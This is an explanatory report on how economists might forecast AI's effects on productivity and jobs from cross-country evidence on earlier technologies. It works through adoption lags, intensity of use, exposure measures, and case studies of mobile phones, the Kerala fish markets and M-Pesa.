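# Using Other Countries' Experience with Past Technologies to Forecast AI's Economic Effects

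## The forecasting question and the ideas it needs

Economists can forecast a new technology's effects in one country by studying the effects of earlier technologies in many countries. Mobile phones, mobile money (payment accounts that run on a phone, without a bank), the internet and industrial robots reached countries in different years. Some countries used them more heavily than others, and the effects on productivity, jobs and income varied too. Artificial intelligence is also spreading unevenly, and governments want to know how it will affect their countries long before those effects appear in national statistics.

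A finance ministry in a middle-income country may have to project output and employment ten years ahead, but nobody has a ten-year record of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the most detailed short record since then comes from the United States. India's Ministry of Finance has been in roughly this position. In the chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* in the Economic Survey for 2025-26, the ministry's annual review of the economy, its economists chose the United States as their case study. They reasoned that the office-heavy US labour market is closest to the frontier of AI use, and that India's services-led economy is moving along a "similar, albeit lagged, trajectory".

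The ministry's economists used American data from March 2016 to July 2025 on non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services to test whether the link between output and employment changed after December 2022. They found that growth in output brought fewer extra jobs after that date than before, with almost no such change in the rest of the private sector. They call this a structural shift and decline to call it an effect of AI. They are right to be cautious, because other things changed for office employers at the same time, including any unwinding of pandemic hiring, and one country's data give only one case from which to separate these causes.

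### Why look at other countries and older technologies

A finding has external validity if it also holds in another place or time. For example, a cake recipe that works in every kitchen of a seaside town can fail in Mexico City, more than two kilometres above sea level, where the thin air makes the batter rise too fast and then collapse. Testing the recipe in more seaside kitchens would not reveal the problem, because they all have the same air pressure.

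The development economists Pritchett and Sandefur (2013) showed in *Context Matters for Size* that, in important cases, the size of an economic policy's effect varies with features of the whole economy or its institutions rather than with the people in the study. Researchers cannot recover that variation by splitting one local sample into subgroups. An American study of AI can compare young workers with old ones and big firms with small ones, but all of those firms operate under American law, and nearly all have reliable electricity and AI tools that work well in their language.

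Comparing countries lets a forecaster see how the same technology performs under different laws, schools and power grids, which one country's experience can't show. If a machine raises output in one country but barely changes it in another, she can look for what differs between the two and ask which one her own country resembles.

Comparing countries needs care because rich countries are ahead on almost everything at once. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, plotted income per person against telegrams per head in 1900, telephone lines in 1950 and internet use in 2000. Richer countries used more of the technology each time. The economists warn that these correlations do not show that the technology raised incomes. Higher incomes also lead people to buy more telephones. Comparisons are more informative where a technology arrived early or late for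 reasons that had little to do with how the country was already doing.

Forecasters look to older technologies because four years of data on AI cannot show its effects over ten years. The obvious candidates are general-purpose technologies, which people use across the economy, which keep improving and which prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard case. An electric motor can drive a lathe, a lift or a refrigerator, and once households had freezers, it became profitable for food companies to develop frozen meals. A bread slicer, by contrast, has only one use. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) places AI in the same class as steam, electricity, computers and the internet.

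A forecaster who knows only that AI is a general-purpose technology knows little about the size or timing of its economic effect. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small fraction of the economy. Computers were also a general-purpose technology, but they raised productivity faster and by more than early steam had.

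### Four quantities that forecasts confuse

A forecast has to distinguish four things: when AI arrives in a country, how many people and firms use it, how much each user gains, and how the whole economy changes. People often confuse these in public debate, for example by citing record sign-ups as evidence of economic growth or a trial with programmers as evidence of an effect on GDP.

Arrival is the easiest to measure. Economists call the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country the adoption lag. For chatbots it has been very short. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, whereas steam took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, by the World Bank's figures. If arrival were all that mattered, AI would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

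A technology can arrive in a country without being widely used there, as when the capital has a telephone exchange but many villages have no telephones. Intensity of use is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to advanced economies. On this measure, AI looks much more like earlier technologies. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries.

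World Bank economists collected studies of AI tools on particular tasks and report gains to users of about 6 to 88 percent. The range is shaky, partly because the 88 percent figure comes from a survey of how productive programmers felt. The largest time saving in a randomised trial on their list is 56 percent, also in programming. The 6 percent figure is an improvement in the novelty and usefulness of creative writing. Minutes saved, output per worker and literary novelty are different units, so the figures should not be averaged.

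The gain from a technology also depends on its complements, the things that raise that gain, as a good road does for a car. Factory owners who bought electric motors had to redesign their buildings before they got the full benefit. With AI, the missing complement can be a skill. In Kenya, researchers gave small-business owners an AI adviser that worked through WhatsApp. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, but those who were doing badly did worse, largely because they more often followed generic advice that did not suit their business. The study covered only one tool in one country. When the complement is a law, a regulator or a labour arrangement, economists call this institutional complementarity.

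For the whole economy, the usual target of a forecast is total factor productivity, which is output not explained by the amount of labour and capital used. Picture a bakery. If the owner buys a second oven and bakes more loaves, the extra capital accounts for the increase. If the same bakers bake more loaves in the same hours with the same ovens, because someone rearranged the shifts, total factor productivity has gone up. For a country the calculation is a subtraction:

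growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

Suppose output grows by 5 percent, capital by 6 and labour by 1, with income shares of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour. Then total factor productivity grows by 5 − 2.4 − 0.6 = 2 percent. Because this figure is a remainder, it also includes any error in measuring output, capital or labour.

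In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from its effects on individual tasks. The method amounts to multiplying the gain on each affected task by that task's share of GDP. The World Bank puts his estimate for the United States at a cumulative rise in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over ten years, and notes that other economists found larger gains using the same approach with more optimistic assumptions.

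An invented example shows how a large gain per task can become a small gain for the whole economy. Suppose AI could do tasks that make up 20 percent of a country's output, people use it for a quarter of those tasks, and each of these becomes 15 percent cheaper. The economy gains 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent. In a second country, AI could do tasks that make up 10 percent of output, and people use it for a tenth of them. The same 15 percent saving yields a gain of 0.15 percent, a fifth as much, even if AI arrived in both countries on the same day.

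The 20 and the 10 percent in that example are levels of exposure, the share of a country's work made up of tasks AI could do or speed up. An insurance clerk, who spends the day on letters, forms and records, has a much more exposed job than a bricklayer. To measure exposure, researchers list the tasks in each occupation, have experts or a language model judge which ones AI could do or speed up, and add up the results.

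The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income ones. The gap is much smaller for jobs in which AI would help the worker, which make up 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies and 18.7 percent in high-income ones, according to the World Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). A ministry in a developing country that looks only at the automation figure will greatly underestimate how much AI could affect its country's jobs.

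Exposure has weaknesses that matter for any forecast built on it. It measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. It rests on judgement and on today's job descriptions, so it misses occupations that do not yet exist and goes out of date as AI improves. Two of the three common measures start from O\*NET, an American database of occupations, and the third draws on task lists from Poland. A clerk in Nairobi may do quite different tasks from a clerk in either country.

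The other half of the ministry's question is about jobs, which cannot be calculated from productivity alone. Firms need fewer people for tasks that AI takes over but more for any new tasks that appear. If lower costs lead to lower prices, firms may also sell more and hire more people. Employment can therefore rise or fall alongside a sizable productivity gain, depending on which effects are larger.

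### Copying the leader, or treating every country as unique

A ministry with little evidence may take the American result and add a delay. An adviser does something similar in a parable from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. He dismisses what a minister knows about her own country's exam results and instead cites the measured effect of a school voucher scheme in Colombia, 0.2 standard deviations.

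There is a reasonable argument for treating a country behind the frontier as a delayed copy of it. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, such countries can improve quickly by adopting existing techniques. In the long run every country grows at the frontier's rate, but countries settle at different distances behind it. A country that stays at half the frontier's level while the frontier advances by 2 percent a year is always about 35 years behind, so in this sense it is a delayed copy.

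But the length of the lag depends on the country's own schools, management, institutions and credit markets, so the ministry has to study its own country anyway. The model also concerns the general level of technology, so it can't be used to predict whether AI will affect the same share of jobs in India as in the United States, which the exposure figures make unlikely. When World Bank economists extended Acemoglu's calculation to 52 countries, they estimated that the productivity gain in advanced economies would be more than double the gain in emerging and developing ones, because exposure and use are both higher in advanced economies.

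The opposite temptation is to say that nothing from abroad applies. According to OUPblog's *Beyond the Anna Karenina principle in economic development*, development practitioners like to adapt the first line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* to say that rich economies are all alike, but each poor one is poor in its own way. Moscona, Nunn and Robinson give this view some support in *Searching for Fish in Trees (緣木求魚)?*, arguing that many of the most successful development episodes of recent decades relied on policies that worked within a country's existing social and cultural traits. India's ministry also leans this way, insisting in the same chapter as the American case study that the country's AI strategy rest on its own economic realities.

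This is sound advice for designing policy, but as a rule for forecasting it rules out too much. If no other country's experience applied, a country's own experience with the telephone would not apply either, since that happened in another century, under other laws and with a different workforce. Some patterns do recur, such as the link between income and use, which held for telegrams, telephones and the internet.

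Pritchett and Sandefur want researchers to evaluate programmes in context, and they object to giving nearly all the weight to the most rigorous study regardless of where it took place. Forecasters can apply this to AI by measuring the differences between countries and including them in their calculations, starting with exposure, use and complements.

### The order of work

The forecaster first looks at how soon past technologies reached each country and how widely they spread there. She then studies four of them closely, because they bear on different parts of the problem. Mobile phones and mobile money are the best-known cases of leapfrogging, which means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one it replaces. The internet helps identify which complements the gains from a technology depend on. Evidence on industrial robots helps determine whether the same technology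 can reduce employment in one country and increase it in another.

After that she chooses the comparison set, the past technologies she will treat as relevantly similar to AI. Choosing it earlier would be a mistake, because two technologies can look alike but differ in the feature that drove the result. Next she applies estimates from some countries to others, adjusting each one for the differences between the countries, and measures how much AI each country actually uses. Only then can she make a forecast for each country, with a range wide enough to allow for a new country behaving differently from the average of the others. Finally, she tests the forecast against what AI has done since 2022 and changes it where it has failed.

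## Measuring how soon and how widely a technology spreads

Economists have been measuring the spread of technologies since the 1950s, and the longest records now go back two centuries. They started with corn.

### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published a study of hybrid corn, a new kind of seed that was spreading through the American Midwest. He tracked the share of corn land that farmers had sown with it. The share crept up for a few years, climbed quickly and then levelled off, tracing a stretched-out S. Griliches described this path with a logistic curve:

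share using the technology in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

The ceiling is the share of potential users who will eventually use the technology, b sets how fast it spreads, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. With a ceiling of 80 percent, a = −4 and b = 0.5, about 1 percent of farmers use the seed in year 0, 40 percent in year 8 and 79 percent in year 16.

Many other technologies have followed this path, and *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) reviews the explanations. Farmers may need to hear about the seed from someone who already uses it, so word spreads slowly while there are few users. Or farmers may differ in how much they would gain from it, and those who would gain the most adopt it first.

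Forecasters can't work out a technology's ceiling from the early years of its adoption curve, which limits the curve's usefulness for forecasting. While users are few, a technology that will level off at 20 percent of the population can follow almost the same path as one that will level off at 80 percent.

The curve also counts users without measuring how much each of them uses the technology. A company where one employee has a computer counts the same as a company where everybody has one. When the economic historian Gregory Clark compared cotton mills in different countries around 1910, he found that most of the difference in productivity came from how intensively the mills used their spindles and looms, which a count of the mills that owned such machines would not measure.

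To account for how heavily technologies are used, Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and their colleagues built the CHAT data set (Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology), which covers 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries. It records amounts, scaled by population or GDP. For payment cards, one measure is the number of transactions per person, which equals the share of people with a card multiplied by the transactions per cardholder. A country can score low because few people have cards or because cardholders seldom use them, and the data don't show which.

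In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) fitted logistic curves to an early version of the CHAT dataset. The fit was poor in 53 percent of the cases they could test, often because countries kept adding cars, trucks and computers, so there was no fixed ceiling. For a typical technology, use varied about five times as much across countries as income per person did.

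### Telling late arrival from shallow use

On a graph of the logarithm of electricity production, the lines for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya have much the same shape: a steep rise, a bend and then a steady climb. They differ mainly in position, with some further to the right and lower down. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, built a model that uses such curves to estimate when a technology arrived in each country. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, they found that adoption came an average of 45 years after invention. Comin and Martí Mestieri then extended the model to also measure how intensively countries used each technology.

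In the model, every technology improves each year, and each year's version is called a vintage. A country with an adoption lag of ten years can use every vintage up to the one that was new ten years ago. A wider range of vintages makes the technology more productive, but each extra vintage adds less than the one before. Use therefore rises quickly just after the technology arrives and more slowly later. If a country's curve is still steep, the technology probably arrived there recently, so the economists can use the curve to estimate an arrival date that nobody recorded.

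Shallow use has a different effect. Taxes on equipment, bad roads or scarce credit can reduce how much of a technology a country uses in every year by the same proportion. The curve keeps its shape but lies lower. Leaving out some adjustments for wages, the relationship is:

log of use relative to GDP = height + trend × t + bend × ln(years since arrival)

Each country has its own height and its own arrival date for each technology, while all countries share the trend and the bend.

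Suppose the bend equals 1 and a technology spreads to three hypothetical countries. It reaches country A five years after its invention and country B 25 years after. It reaches country C at the same time as A, but C uses 54 percent as much of it. Thirty years after the invention, A has had the technology for 25 years and B for 5, so B uses 20 percent as much as A. By year 130, A has had it for 125 years and B for 105, so B uses 84 percent as much as A, while C still uses 54 percent as much. In the full model, a late country always stays slightly behind because its best vintage is older, but most of the gap caused by a late start closes.

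Around year 48, B and C both use a little over half as much as A, but for different reasons. B needs only time, while C needs somebody to remove whatever is holding use down. A forecaster can't tell the two cases apart from one year's figures and needs several years of data, including the early years in which the curve bends.

For many countries those early years are missing. Comin and Mestieri kept only estimates that were statistically precise and did not date a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. In their 2014 work, 67 percent of country-technology pairs passed. For 31 percent of pairs, Comin and Hobijn could also reject the assumption that all countries share the same bend. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any one country.

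### Earlier arrival, wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied the model to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared 17 mostly Western countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. The average adoption lag was 42 years, and the other countries used technologies 47 percent as intensively as the Western group.

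Over 200 years, adoption lags shrank everywhere, and they shrank faster in the countries that had started out slower. But the gap in intensity of use widened, and the newer the technology, the further non-Western countries fell short of the Western level. In the regression in Comin and Mestieri's 2014 chapter, non-Western use is about 68 percent of the Western level for a technology from 1820 and 28 percent for one from 1983, the date they give the internet.

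This can be true even though *Five Facts* found that gaps within a typical technology closed by about 4 percent a year. Like country B, a late country narrows its gap with the leaders in each technology over time, but it may level off below them, and that level has been lower for newer technologies.

The divergence in use has greatly affected income. In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put the trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into their model, the income gap widened by a factor of 2.9, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Long adoption lags accounted for much of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use accounted for it in the twentieth.

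These shares come from a model, so they depend on its assumptions about how use turns into productivity. Comin and Mestieri used a model because an ordinary regression would mix up the effect of technology on income with the effect of income on technology. They don't try to explain why use diverged. Still, their result suggests that even if chatbots reach every country at once, income gaps can widen through differences in use, as they did in the twentieth century.

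### The 2026 estimates

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, updated these measurements in 2026. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by its economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network to the older list, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. Of the 2,233 country-technology pairs, 1,275 passed the quality tests. The average lag was 41 years. The table shows some of the results, with intensity of use converted from logarithms to percentages.

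| Technology | Invention date | Average lag (years) | Use relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 2G networks | 1991 | 8 | 110% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
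| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, but their tables imply a figure of about 43 percent. The 53 percent is an average over all 1,275 pairs, including 347 from advanced economies, which average 100 percent by construction. The percentages in the table above also include advanced economies, so they understate the shortfall in developing economies wherever use is below the advanced level.

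The economists also asked how much of the variation in adoption lags comes from the country and how much from the technology. Knowing only the country accounts for 28 percent of the variation. Knowing only the technology accounts for 58 percent, and knowing both accounts for 72 percent. The separate figures add up to more than 72 because they overlap. The data cover about 30 technologies for an average advanced economy but only 12 for an average African one, so some differences between technologies are also differences between the countries with records. About 14 percent of the variation belongs to the country alone, 44 percent to the technology alone, and 14 percent could belong to either. (The paper's text gives the overlap as 28 percent, but that is the share that neither accounts for.)

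A forecast of when AI will arrive in a country depends more on the technologies used for comparison than on the country. Much of this technology effect probably reflects when each technology was invented, since the list runs from 1779 to 2009 and adoption lags fell throughout that period.

### Predicting the arrival of a technology from 2022

Fink and colleagues fitted an equation that relates the lag to the date of invention:

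ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology from 2022, the equation puts the log of the lag at 4.350 − 0.0111 × 202 = 2.108, which is a lag of 8.2 years. The economists also fitted the equation separately to technologies from before and after 1990. The pre-1990 version gives 4.255 − 0.00923 × 202 = 2.391, or 10.9 years. The post-1990 version gives 11.96 − 0.0570 × 202 = 0.446, or 1.6 years.

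The same data set thus gives answers that differ by a factor of seven, and each equation has a problem. The post-1990 equation uses only 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive versions of one technology. The pre-1990 equation leaves out every technology that spread after the internet did.

The all-period equation gives implausible results when it is split by type of country. For a technology from 2022, it predicts a lag of 10 years in advanced economies and 8 in developing ones. Lags fell faster in developing economies, so the two lines cross at around 1980, and the equation predicts that poor countries get later technologies before rich ones. That is a sign that a forecaster has extended the trend too far.

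Chatbots spread faster than all three predictions implied. According to WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of the agency's 2026 report on intellectual property, people in almost every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release. It could spread this quickly because the internet was already in place.

Even that record depends on the start date chosen. An economist could date AI from ChatGPT's release in 2022; from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models; or from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name.

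| Date for AI | All-period equation | Pre-1990 equation | Post-1990 equation | Actual years to ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 17.1 | 20.1 | does not apply | 66 |
| 2017 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 2022 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0 |

If AI is dated from 2022, it spread faster than any other technology in the data. If it is dated from 1956, it took more than three times as long to spread as the equations predict. If it is dated from 2017, the time it took falls between the predictions.

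The data set does not settle the matter because it dates technologies by different conventions. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway but solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell. They date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and estimate an average lag of 37 years. That puts the average arrival in 2010, the year their electric-car records begin, so the lag may reflect when the records start more than when the cars arrived.

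It helps to decide first what counts as AI's arrival in a country. If it means that people there can use a chatbot, 2022 is the natural date to start measuring the lag. If it means that a bank there runs software that learns from data, the starting date is decades earlier and the lag will be longer.

### Six years or twenty for the internet

Choosing the end point of a lag causes as much trouble as choosing its start. In its summary of the *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank compares earlier general-purpose technologies with AI and reports that steam took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. WIPO puts the internet's lag at only 6 years.

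WIPO and the World Bank measure different lags. WIPO counts from a technology's invention to its first appearance in a country and averages over all countries, including rich ones. The full text of the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts from when high-income countries began using a technology to when lower-income countries adopted it "widely". A few thousand people with internet access would be enough to end WIPO's lag, while the World Bank's would continue for years. For electricity, however, WIPO's lag is longer, at 49 years compared with the World Bank's 40.

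Some economists also measure a technology's usage lag, the number of years since the United States used the technology as intensively as a given country does now. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. The lag doesn't measure when electricity reached Uruguay. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) reports that in 1970, 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year of the first Model T, although cars had reached many of them long before.

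How remarkable AI's spread looks depends on these definitions. The World Bank compares the 20 years it gives for the internet to be widely adopted with the time middle-income countries took to supply half of ChatGPT's traffic. But a share of traffic does not measure how widely a technology has been adopted. Middle-income countries also have about three-quarters of the world's people, so half of the traffic is less than their share by population.

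A fair comparison measures how long both technologies took to reach the same milestone. ChatGPT took days to reach first use, while the internet took 6 years. The internet took about 20 years to become widely adopted in low-income countries, and AI has not yet reached that point, because so few internet users there have taken up ChatGPT.

### Coverage counted as use

The last three rows in WIPO's table of results seem to show that the old pattern of shallow use has ended. Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use 2G networks 110 percent as intensively as advanced economies do, 3G networks 98 percent and 4G networks 135 percent. They call this compelling evidence that countries leapfrogged landlines. They also find that developing economies have been narrowing the gap in intensity of use since 1990.

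However, the data for these networks show how many people live within range of a signal, including people who have never owned a phone. The same study's figures for cellphones and the internet are 43 and 44 percent of the level in advanced economies, similar to electricity. The mobile networks are the only post-1990 technologies in the data, so the finding that the gap is closing depends entirely on coverage.

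The model probably inflates the network figures further, because it measures intensity relative to GDP. If two countries each have ten million people, all within range of a mast, and one economy is four times the size of the other, the poorer country has four times as much coverage per dollar of GDP. It therefore looks like the heavier user even if people there make no more calls. The 2G estimate is also weak because only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data passed the quality tests, and because the records start nine years after the first network opened, when the steep part of the curve was already over in many places.

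The mistake also affects forecasts for AI. Like the lag equations, Fink and colleagues' equations for intensity of use in developing economies can be applied to a technology from 2022. The pre-1990 version predicts an intensity of use equal to 29 percent of the level in advanced economies, while the post-1990 version, which is based on coverage, predicts 151 percent. In April 2025, 5.8 percent of internet users in upper-middle-income countries were using ChatGPT, less than a quarter of the rate in high-income countries.

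## Judging whether a country can skip a stage: mobile phones and mobile money

Morocco leapfrogged landlines by going almost straight to mobile phones. In 1995, after many years of slow investment, it had 4 landlines for every 100 people and almost no mobile phones. By 2003 it had 24 mobile phones per 100 people and still only 4 landlines. These figures come from a chapter by the economists Leonard Waverman, Meloria Meschi and Melvyn Fuss in *Africa* (2005), a collection of studies published by the mobile operator Vodafone.

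A country can leapfrog in a technology without catching up with richer countries, though people often talk as if the two went together. Morocco skipped a stage in one technology and remained much poorer than France. A forecaster needs separate evidence on whether a country can skip a stage and how much it would gain by doing so.

### Why a leader may stay with the old technology

Economists also use the word leapfrogging for one country overtaking another. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains how success with an old technology can cause a country to lose its lead. In the eighteenth century the Dutch led the world in shipping, banking and trade, so they had little interest in cotton spinning, and the somewhat poorer English took it up.

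In their model, Britain leads and America lags. Both can grow food equally well, but Britain has long practice in manufacturing, so it makes the manufactured goods, and its workers earn more. Practice makes a country's workers more productive, and the know-how stays in that country. Then somebody invents a new manufacturing technique. It would beat the old one if workers had equal practice in both, but nobody has practised it yet, so at first British workers produce less with it. American firms will adopt it if:

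starting output per worker with the new technique ÷ British output per worker with the old one > American wage ÷ British wage

Suppose a British worker makes 100 units a day with the old technique and any beginner makes 40 with the new one. A British firm that switched would pay two and a half times as much for labour per unit. But if American wages are a third of British wages, an American firm using the new technique can make each unit for about 17 percent less than a British firm using the old one. The Americans start producing and get better with practice, while the British have little left to learn about the old technique, so the Americans can eventually overtake them.

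British firms can foresee this and still not switch. In the model, firms across the whole national industry share know-how, so each does better by waiting than by paying to learn the new technology early and sharing the benefit with its rivals.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for a country to overtake the leader. Wages must be much higher in the leading country. The new technology must look unproductive to producers experienced with the old one, that experience must not help much with the new technology, and the new technology must eventually be much better.

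Mobile phones met these conditions only in part. Rich countries adopted mobiles even though they already had landlines. Sweden, for example, had the most mobile phones per person of any country between 1996 and 2003. Poor countries therefore did not overtake rich ones, but they avoided the expense of a landline network, for reasons that have more to do with engineering and business than with wages.

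### Why phones could skip the landline

A landline company has to run a wire to every home and office, while a mobile company can put up one mast, sell service to everyone within range and use the income to build the next. Waverman and colleagues cite an estimate that a mobile network costs half as much per connection as a landline network. It also needs fewer customers to cover its costs. Landlines were not practical in mountainous Bhutan.

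Prepaid credit let companies serve people who had no bank account or credit record, and neighbours could share a handset. Callers also didn't need to be able to read, unlike computer users. Most importantly, people could use a mobile phone for voice calls, the landline's main use, without needing a landline at the other end.

These advantages were available everywhere, but countries used them to very different degrees. In 2003 Morocco had 24 mobile phones per 100 people and neighbouring Algeria had 5, while the Philippines had 27 and Indonesia 9. Vodafone attributes such gaps to income, handset prices, import taxes, geography and whether governments let new companies compete with the old telephone monopoly. So even when a country has a cheap way to skip a stage, it may be slow to use it.

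### What phones did for fish and grain

The most detailed evidence on what phones changed comes from the coast of Kerala, in southern India. Before phones arrived, fishermen at sea could not learn prices in other villages, and they sold almost all their catch at the nearest beach. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) describes the result at Badagara on the morning of 14 January 1997, when eleven fishermen found no buyers and dumped their sardines in the sea. At two beaches within fifteen kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish, even though the price there was nearly 10 rupees a kilogram.

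Jensen surveyed 300 fishing crews at fifteen beach markets every week from September 1996 to May 2001. Mobile companies reached the three parts of this coast in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. Their masts in coastal cities sent a signal 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. Because of the staggered rollout, Jensen could compare markets that had just gained phones with markets further along the coast that had not. This removes the effect of anything that changed along the whole coast at once.

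In the first region, the gap between the highest and lowest price on a given morning fell from 7.60 rupees a kilogram to 1.86. Over the same period it fell only from 8.19 to 7.30 in the second region and from 8.24 to 7.27 in the third. Prices in those regions converged when phones reached them. Before phones, 5 to 8 percent of crews failed to sell their catch on an average day, and afterwards almost none did. About a third of crews began selling outside their home area. Fishermen's profits rose by 8 percent on average, and consumers paid 4 percent less.

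Critics have since disputed Jensen's methods and his account of how phones produced the result. Even if his findings are right, the gains depended on local conditions. Sardines spoil within a day, so knowing the day's price is valuable. The fishermen already owned boats that could reach another beach, and they told Jensen that they were free to sell to anyone. Elsewhere, a fisherman who borrows from a buyer may have to sell to that buyer even if he has a phone.

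The size of the effect can vary widely. *Information from markets near and far* (Aker 2010) found that the arrival of mobile service in Niger between 2001 and 2006 reduced differences in grain prices across markets by 10 to 16 percent, with larger reductions where travel between markets was costly. In Kerala, the comparable measure of price differences fell by about three-quarters. *Mobile Phone Coverage and Producer Markets*, a follow-up study of the prices Niger's farmers received, found a 6 percent reduction for cowpeas, which keep longer than fish but still spoil.

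Phones brought prices closer together in both places, so a forecaster in 2007 could reasonably have predicted that they would do the same in a third country, but it would have been a serious mistake to predict the size of the effect from Kerala alone.

### From one market to a whole economy

In *Telecommunications Infrastructure and Economic Development* (2000; final version 2001), Röller and Waverman tried to separate the effect of telephones on income from the effect of income on telephones. They used data from 21 mostly rich countries over 20 years to estimate four linked equations, which covered output, demand for phone lines, investment in the network, and how that investment turns into lines.

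Röller and Waverman first estimated that telephones accounted for 92 percent of economic growth in these countries, a share they considered far too high. They then allowed for permanent differences between countries, such as institutions that help both growth and telephone companies. This one reasonable adjustment cut the share to about a third, which they still thought rather large.

They also found that the effect roughly doubled once a country had more than 40 lines per 100 people, about one per household. A telephone is more useful when it can reach more people. The developing countries they studied averaged 4 lines per 100 people, so they warned that adding a few lines there might bring limited gains.

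Five years later, Waverman and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about mobile phones. Using 1980 to 2003 data from 92 countries, they estimated that mobile phones might raise growth twice as much in developing countries as in rich ones, because mobiles were often people's first telephones. A developing country with 10 more mobile phones per 100 people would have grown 0.59 percentage points faster each year. GSMA's *What is the impact of mobile telephony on economic growth?* (2012) estimated that a 10 percent increase in mobile phone use raised total factor productivity by 4.2 percentage points in the long run. GSMA represents mobile operators, which had an interest in a high estimate.

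Kenny (2011), in *Overselling Broadband*, tested the 2005 estimate against Argentina, which went from about 1 mobile phone per 100 people in 1995 to 117. If every 10 phones per 100 people added about 0.6 percentage points to growth, Argentina should have grown 7 points a year faster than before. Its growth over the previous 20 years had averaged only 2.4 percent. Kenny concluded that the economists had probably failed to remove the effect of income on phone ownership.

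Waverman and colleagues had tested for that problem, and 117 phones per 100 people is far more than most countries in their data had. But a forecaster would have wanted to apply the estimate to a future with many more phones. The cross-country figures support the view that phones helped, but they are too fragile to use for estimating the next technology's effect on growth.

### In range and offline

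Building mobile networks did not get everyone to use them. In 2024, 96 percent of the world's people lived within range of mobile internet, but 3.1 billion of them did not use it (GSMA, 2025). *$3.5-trillion hides in digital divide* (Russo, 2026) reports a newer study by GSMA Intelligence, the industry body's research arm, that still gives 3.1 billion, out of about 3.4 billion people in total who did not use mobile internet at the end of 2025. By these figures, about nine in ten people who don't use mobile internet already live within range of a signal.

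The gap between coverage and use is wider in Africa. EconoTimes' *Africa's Mobile Internet Use Trails Coverage by 64%, GSMA Says* (2026) reports that coverage was 92 percent at the end of 2025, while 28 percent of people used mobile internet on their own device. The 28 percent excludes people who go online with a relative's phone, so it somewhat understates access.

The main obstacle for many is the lack of a suitable phone. Of the 3.1 billion people who are within network range but offline, about 2 billion do not have a device that can go online, according to BusinessDay's *Rising smartphone costs in developing nations identified as a major barrier*. Africa skipped copper phone lines, but a phone that only makes calls still cannot go online after the operator upgrades the network. Basic mobile phones and smartphones are therefore separate stages, and each requires a separate purchase.

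### M-Pesa in Kenya

Kenya's largest mobile operator, Safaricom, launched the mobile money service M-Pesa in March 2007. A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who adds the same amount to the customer's phone account. The customer sends money by text message, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. A worker in Nairobi who might previously have given a bus driver an envelope of cash to deliver could now pay a parent in a distant village within seconds.

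By 2011 M-Pesa had about 14 million users, roughly a third of Kenya's population. Kenny notes that it ran on ordinary, slow mobile connections, although an international commission promoting broadband had cited mobile payments as a reason to build fast networks. Kenyans could therefore skip bank branches without waiting for broadband.

Mobile money in Kenya still relied on banks. Safaricom had to keep customers' money in a trust held at commercial banks. The Central Bank of Kenya let Safaricom start the service without becoming a bank. Safaricom also had most of the country's mobile customers, so a new user could expect relatives to be on the same network.

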